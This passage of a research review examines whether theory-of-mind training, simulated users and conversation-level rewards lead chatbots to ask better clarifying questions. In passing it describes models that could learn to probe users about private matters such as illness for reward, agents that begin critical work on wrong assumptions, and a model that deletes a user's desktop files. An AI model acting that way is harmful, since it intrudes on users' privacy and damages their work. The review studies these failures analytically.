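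Participants hardly agreed about which version was best. Gong and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.0152 for GPT-4o and 0.00394 for Llama. To test whether a value of W could be due to chance, a researcher multiplies it by the number of participants and by one less than the number of versions. For GPT-4o, this gives

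0.0152 × 50 × 3 = 2.28.

Random rankings would produce a number at least this large about half the time (p = 0.52). For Llama, they would do so 94% of the time.

The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a W of 0.10, which Gong and colleagues describe as weak but perceivable agreement, but it could have missed a smaller shared preference. W can also be near zero when people have strong but opposing preferences. For example, it would be zero if half the participants ranked the versions one way and the other half ranked them in reverse. In this study, some participants wanted sympathy before advice, while others found this long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do.

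### Why the techniques may have failed

These results are evidence against the idea that higher scores on theory-of-mind tests lead to better conversations. They are weaker evidence against the capacity explanation, because the techniques may not have improved the relevant capacity. GPT-4o barely improved on Hi-ToM. Llama's large gain came from training on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, both of which Zhong and colleagues found to contain shortcuts, so it may have learned more about the test stories than about people.

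The perspective-taking prompt resembles the test proposed earlier for the use explanation, in which a model writes down what the user knows and wants before it replies. But this prompt ends by telling the model not to show its thinking. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B don't reason in hidden text before they answer, so they couldn't write the inference down first. Wilf and colleagues had already found that SimToM was less effective when its two steps were combined in one prompt. A fairer test would have the model describe the user in one message, then give it that description along with the request.

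Neither prompt tells the model it may ask the user questions. The foresee-and-reflect prompt mentions ambiguities in the request, but it has the model address them by adding information to the current answer. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a user says only, "I took photos at an art gallery." The unaltered model invites questions, while the prompted versions speculate about what the user might want to ask. A model following such a prompt might correctly infer that the job applicant is worried about her two years out of work, then write three paragraphs of advice about career gaps without asking what happened.

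Some participants complained that models "just jump into solutions" and should "ask questions like a computer tech would". Others received generic advice they had already tried. Gong and colleagues scored the replies but didn't count clarifications or other grounding acts, so the study doesn't show whether the techniques changed how often the models asked questions.

The user study's design would also have made the benefit of asking a question hard to see. Participants ranked each reply before they could see what it led to, and a version of the model conducted a whole conversation only if the participant chose it in every round. The study didn't include coding or editing, where a misunderstanding can waste a lot of work.

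### Teaching with a simulated mind

Tests like ToMi supply a correct answer about a character's beliefs, but recorded conversations rarely supply one about a user's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, avoided this difficulty by inventing the user. Their simulator gives each user a persona and keeps a structured record of the user's state, including goals, values, mood, current concerns and trust in the assistant. At each turn, it

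1. updates the state in the light of the conversation so far;
2. writes the user's next message from that state;
3. has an assistant called the Oracle, which can read the state, write a reply.

A second model, the student, then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone. The student never sees the user's state, in training or in use, so it has to learn which signs in the conversation call for which kind of reply. The training set contained 3,312 dialogue examples and 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users.

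Wang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on separate benchmarks. The largest gains were on PrefEval, which tests whether a model's replies follow preferences that the user revealed earlier. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.4% to 56.8%, Llama 3.1 8B from 24.5% to 65.4%, and OLMo 3 7B by 26.6 points. GPT-4o-mini, which played both the user and the Oracle, scored 21.1% on the same test. Copying its ordinary behaviour can't explain the trained models' higher scores, so the gains must come at least partly from how Wang and colleagues constructed the examples.

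Theory-of-mind scores did not always rise with the quality of the replies. On BigToM, a set of false-belief stories in everyday settings, Llama's score for predicting beliefs rose from 18.5% to 43.3%, and Qwen's from 31.0% to 44.0%. OLMo became much better at following users' preferences, but its score fell by 8.2 points for predicting beliefs and by 7.0 points for predicting actions.

Wang and colleagues separated the two skills further by training one version of Llama only on the dialogues and another only on the questions and answers. The theory-of-mind column gives the average score on ToMi and two BigToM tasks.

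| Training data | Theory of mind | Following preferences in replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Dialogues only | 46.3 | 66.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 52.3 | 22.7 |
| Both | 57.1 | 65.4 |

Training Llama to answer questions about users raised its theory-of-mind score by about 12 points but did not improve its replies. Training it to reply to users greatly improved its replies but improved its theory of mind only a little. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions were trained on different amounts of data, but it agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that better answers on tests don't by themselves lead to better conversation.

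The method has a weakness that matters for grounding. An Oracle that can read the user's mind has little reason to ask a question. Suppose that 60% of the simulated users who write "write me a cover letter" want a nursing job and 40% want an accounting job. The Oracle writes the right letter every time. The student sees the same request in both cases, so if it learns its task perfectly, it will write a nursing letter 60% of the time and an accounting letter the other 40%. It will then be right in

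0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases, when a single question would have settled the matter. Training on well-informed replies teaches a model to use the hints that a conversation contains. When there are no hints, it teaches the model to guess.

The student model may also learn how the simulator behaves instead of how people do. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides of every training conversation, so it may have hinted at a user's hidden worry in ways that were easy for it to address. Real users can contradict themselves, hide things for reasons of their own, or have needs that the simulator's record doesn't include. Human reviewers checked 1,240 of the conversations and judged 98% of them coherent and consistent with the user's state, but a conversation can pass that check without resembling a real one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the trained models with real users over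 long conversations.

### Predicting the user's next reply

A model could also learn to predict what a user will say without stating what the user believes. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft before showing it if the predicted reply was a complaint. For example, if the model predicts that the job applicant will say "this is too long", it can shorten the letter before she sees it. The model can also ask a question instead of drafting.

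During training, another model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and supplied the real replies, including replies to drafts that the assistant had discarded. For each draft, the prediction part of the training minimised

−(1/n) × log P(the user's reply | the conversation and the draft),

where n is the number of tokens in the reply and P is the probability that the assistant gave to it. The smaller this number, the better the assistant had anticipated the reply. Zeng and colleagues combined this with a GRPO reward for completing the task with little effort from the user.

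On collaborative maths problems, the trained model reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. To isolate the effect of prediction, the researchers removed the training in prediction but kept the same reward and the same cycle of drafting and revising. The model trained in prediction did better on every task, and its users needed to write 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

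This is the best evidence so far that a better model of the user can improve a conversation. Unlike in the belief tests, the assistant learned to predict reactions to its own words and could act on each prediction immediately. But Qwen3-32B played the user in both training and testing, so the assistant may have learned what that model writes when it plays a dissatisfied user. A real applicant might object to something else or leave without saying anything.

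A model also can't use prediction to learn a fact that only the user knows. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model becomes overconfident when it revises its draft based on such a guess, and that it should ask the user instead.

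## Training models to ask questions and to serve whole conversations

If chatbots seldom ask questions because training rewards them for answering, developers could get them to ask more by changing the reward, without teaching them anything about minds. Several research groups have done this by rewarding questions for what they lead to later in the conversation. Their models ask more useful questions, at least with simulated users, but also more needless ones.

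### Keeping the questions that lead to good answers

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model on its own best questions. The method uses three models. The Questioner, Mistral 7B, receives a task, such as advising someone on how to prepare for a job interview. The Roleplayer, Mixtral, plays a user with an invented life story that the Questioner can't see. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the life story and writes an ideal answer for that user. In each round of training:

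1. the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer about the same task, each with up to three turns of questions;
2. each conversation gets a score, log P(ideal answer | task, conversation), where P is the probability that the original, untrained Questioner gives to the Oracle's answer;
3. the Questioner writes its own answer after the best-scoring conversation;
4. the researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions from that conversation and on the answer.

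A question scores well if the reply makes the ideal answer easier to predict. For example, one invented user is an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes and has an interview coming up. Once the Questioner learns where she works, advice about checking her internet connection before the interview becomes easier to predict.

Andukuri and colleagues tested the model on 50 new tasks with ten new simulated users. GPT-4 judged whether the trained or the untrained model's answer suited the user better. After two rounds of training, the trained model won 72% of the comparisons. It won up to 65% when Mistral 7B played the user and up to 62% when Gemma 7B did. No real people took part, and GPT-4 also wrote the life stories and ideal answers.

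Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the untrained model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% when the conversations came from the model after a third round of training. The trained model had evidently also learned to use the replies better. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking.

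STaR-GATE also doesn't teach a model to decide whether to ask. The researchers set the number of turns at random and then prompted for an answer, so the Questioner never had to judge whether it had enough information to answer.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

In preference data, raters tend to favour direct answers over clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed letting raters see what a question leads to. Each rater replies to the question, reads the model's next answer, and then compares that answer with a direct one.

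One of their examples is the ambiguous word "football". Suppose five people ask which team has won the most football titles, three meaning American football and two meaning soccer. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how many of them would be satisfied.

| Model's first reply | Satisfied at once | Satisfied after the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names an American football team | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
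| Asks "American football or soccer?" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Asks "Men's or women's teams?" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The direct answer beats both questions if raters judge only the first reply, but asking about the sport wins if they judge the result. Asking about men's or women's teams only ties with the direct answer, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of answering, so training discourages that question. The same rule discourages a good question if the model can't use the replies. A model that asked about the sport but still satisfied only three people would learn to answer directly.

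Zhang and colleagues used a model instead of recruiting raters for this. They took real Google searches that several annotators had answered and had the model play each annotator, replying to the clarifying question based on the answer that annotator had given.

They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. F1 scores are high when a model's answers include the expected ones and few others. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after fine-tuning to ask a question every time. Further training with a reward model based on one-turn preferences gave a score of 30.9, while training on the results of each question raised it to 36.5. The other two models also did best when trained on the results of each question, scoring 4 to 5 points higher than with one-turn preferences.

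Some of this improvement probably occurred because the simulated users already knew the answers. On questions with only one correct answer, where there should have been little to clarify, Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. A real user looking up a fact usually can't give such hints.

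Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when a question was clear and its own answer was right, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice. The model seems to have learned more about when its answers were reliable than about when people's questions were ambiguous.

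### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the reward to other kinds of reply, including drafts and suggestions. To score a reply, they have a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reward is the average, across these continuations, of

task success + a judge's rating of the interaction − a penalty for length.

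Training then makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The length penalty covers everything the user has to read and write, so a question has to save enough work later to make up for the reading and writing it adds.

In one case, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The model could immediately write code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want, or it could first ask how to split the text and handle errors. A judge that rates helpfulness scores the code higher. A test of the code gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward includes the next two or three turns, the question scores much higher, because the code that follows it passes every test.

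Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task and compared it with the original model, which they tested with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table gives results for the version trained on fresh simulated conversations with preference optimisation. The writing score, BLEU, measures how closely the final document matches a published article.

| Model | Writing | Code that passed its tests (%) | Maths (%) | Interactivity in writing (%) |
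|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline. That is only 2 to 4 points, which could be due to chance on any one task, but all four versions they trained beat both baselines on every task. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity.

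Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 201 online workers, who were each assigned one of the three assistants and asked to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and finished 10.4% faster. They also finished 15.6% faster than users of the model that had only been told to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. One user of that model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

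This is good evidence that the training helps with open-ended writing, including tasks like the cover letter. However, participants had to continue for at least eight turns. People in a long conversation may welcome a talkative assistant more than someone who wants one quick draft and can leave at any time would.

### Practising on realistic users

All three methods train a model on simulated users, who are often more cooperative and write more clearly than real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reward for the whole conversation, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on user messages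 from WildChat.

In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. The first assistant's rewards had risen steadily during training, so the problem was not obvious, but those rewards reflected success with an unusually easy simulated partner.

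Giving the role-playing simulator a personality, such as an impatient one, improved the assistant trained with it on WildBench, a set of real requests, but that assistant still did worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned. WildBench's requests come from WildChat, which was also used to train the fine-tuned simulator. This overlap may favour that simulator, so the study with people is stronger evidence.

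These results seem to conflict with the *CollabLLM* study, in which an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did help people. The studies used different assistants and rewards, and Wu and colleagues tested only writing. Suh and colleagues found their largest gains over role-play training in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and no reliable difference in maths or coding. A role-playing simulator may be good enough for some purposes, but an assistant's improvement with one doesn't establish that it will help people.

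*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) tries to make simulators more realistic by rewarding replies that a judge model can't tell from the real user's. So far the method has been tested on open-ended chat and forum discussions. It would be useful to know whether such a simulator also gives realistic answers to clarifying questions, including "I don't know".

### Learning when not to ask

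Rewarding a model for the whole conversation should in principle teach it when a question isn't worth asking. The *CollabLLM* results show partial success. Wu and colleagues tested their coding assistant on questions about short texts, a task it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%.

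The difference between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the trained model was better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Whether users would notice depends on how common ambiguity is. If 10 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 5 useful questions and 25 needless ones.

Later studies try to teach models more precise judgement about asking questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information its answer adds and uses labelled examples to train the model on when to ask. The paper criticises methods that reward only the final outcome, because they don't identify which turn was responsible. With those methods, a needless question in a successful conversation can get as much credit as the question that solved the problem.

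*When to Ask, When to Answer*, the study in which a model must work out which object a user means, shows that such a reward can also lead a model to ask too few questions. In one training run with GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, yet its average reward was still 0.88. With the paper's own method, which learns how many questions to ask, the model asked the right number and then chose the right object in 85% of two-question cases and 56% of three-question cases, compared with 66% and 25% for GRPO. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on the two-question cases, so the method's main advantage was in the three-question cases.

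A clarifying question, even a well-timed one, helps only if the model can use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that fine-tuning greatly improved models' handling of ambiguous questions, but answering correctly after the clarification remained the main difficulty. This agrees with the *STaR-GATE* experiment in which the untrained model gained little from the trained model's conversations. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) therefore tests the whole sequence of choosing a helpful question, using the reply, and deciding when to stop.

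### Questions during long tasks

Deciding when to ask matters more when a model works alone for a long time, because a wrong assumption can waste hours or change files that the user needed. *LHAW* (2026) tests models on long tasks after removing important details from the instructions. It uses separate labels for models that begin critical work before asking and models that ask too little to recover the missing details. It also labels a model as falsely confident if the model makes an assumption without seeking confirmation, even if it states the assumption.

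That last rule is strict, since stating an easily reversed assumption may be better than stopping work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies when an agent should ask. According to the paper, earlier tests of long tasks did not vary this timing. It also reports that models in the *LHAW* tests used very different clarification strategies, and that clarification generally recovers only part of the performance lost to incomplete instructions.

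Across 700 programming tasks with missing information, *Asking What Matters* (2026) estimates how much each kind of information contributes to success, and it examines which questions users can answer. Users could more often answer questions about behaviour they could observe, asked at a suitable technical level, than questions about a program's internal state. For example, someone whose website has stopped working can say what appears on the screen but probably not which variable has the wrong value.

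Using these findings to reward questions brings training closer to the decision rule that a question is worth asking only if the user can probably answer it. The reward then also includes a simple theory of what users know, even though nobody asks the model to describe the user's mind.

### Questions about private matters

A model rewarded for drawing out information may learn to ask for more than it needs. In the *STaR-GATE* data, an astrophysicist's life story mentions that she likes sailing and exchanges letters with a stranger. GPT-4's ideal answer about preparing for an interview includes both details, comparing unexpected interview questions to "the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". The Questioner's score depends on making this answer more likely, so it could benefit from asking about her letters, which have nothing to do with the interview.

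The score does not penalize intrusive questions. A simulated user also faces no harm from revealing a bereavement or a recent break-up, both of which appear in these life stories. A real job applicant might have spent her two years out of work recovering from an illness. A chatbot could begin writing the letter after asking whether she wants it to mention the gap, without asking what caused it.

The length penalty in *CollabLLM* discourages long exchanges but applies in the same way to questions about writing style and questions about illness. Developers could add a separate penalty for sensitive questions, or write ideal answers that include a personal detail only where it makes the advice more useful. They would still have to decide which details count as sensitive, and users will disagree about that.

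### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has long left models to judge when to ask questions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists a guideline from an earlier version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) advises models that take actions to consider which of those actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. It gives the example of a user who asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

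OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

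The new version still allows replies other than a question. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The document also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A chatbot could follow this advice by giving the football enthusiast two short answers, one for each sport, but two complete cover letters for different jobs would be less useful.

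Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

Such documents describe how developers intend models to behave, and training determines how far the models comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

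### Whether the training builds a model of the user

None of the three main methods trained a model to answer questions about beliefs, yet all of them led models to ask more useful questions. The models may already have been able to judge users well enough and only lacked an incentive to ask. Or they may have learned to model users during training, because predicting what people want and know helped them earn more reward.

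The *STaR-GATE* result doesn't require the Questioner to model the individual user well or to get much practice at doing so. The Questioner has seen only the task before its first question, so it can't adapt that question to the person. It can do well by learning how people with the same request usually differ, for example in their experience and the kind of job they want. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained to choose between asking and answering also seems to have relied more on its own chances of being right than on what the user might mean.

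The *CollabLLM* model is more likely to have learned something about users, since it got better at identifying ambiguous questions in an unfamiliar task. But it could have learned to recognise ambiguous wording without considering who wrote it. One participant in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given, which suggests it didn't always keep track of the individual user.

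A better test would use pairs of users who make the same request after telling the model different things. For example, one applicant might say she wants a job on a children's ward but not mention her experience, while another might describe her experience in detail but not name the job. Before and after training, researchers could instruct the model to ask each applicant exactly one question, then count how often it asked for something that applicant had left out and could supply. Fixing the number of questions would prevent the model from scoring higher just by asking more often.

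If the untrained model already chose the right question for each applicant, it had the necessary ability and training only made it more likely to ask. If the untrained model asked both applicants the same question but the trained model adapted its question to each, training improved its ability to model the user. If neither model adapted its question, the benefits of training must have come from questions that are useful to almost everyone.

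The researchers should also ask both models directly what each applicant knows and wants. A trained model might choose better questions without getting better at describing the applicants, much as happened with Llama in *Mind2Dialogue*. Repeating the test with users unlike those in training would show whether the model had learned to respond to people's differences or memorised a few kinds of user.
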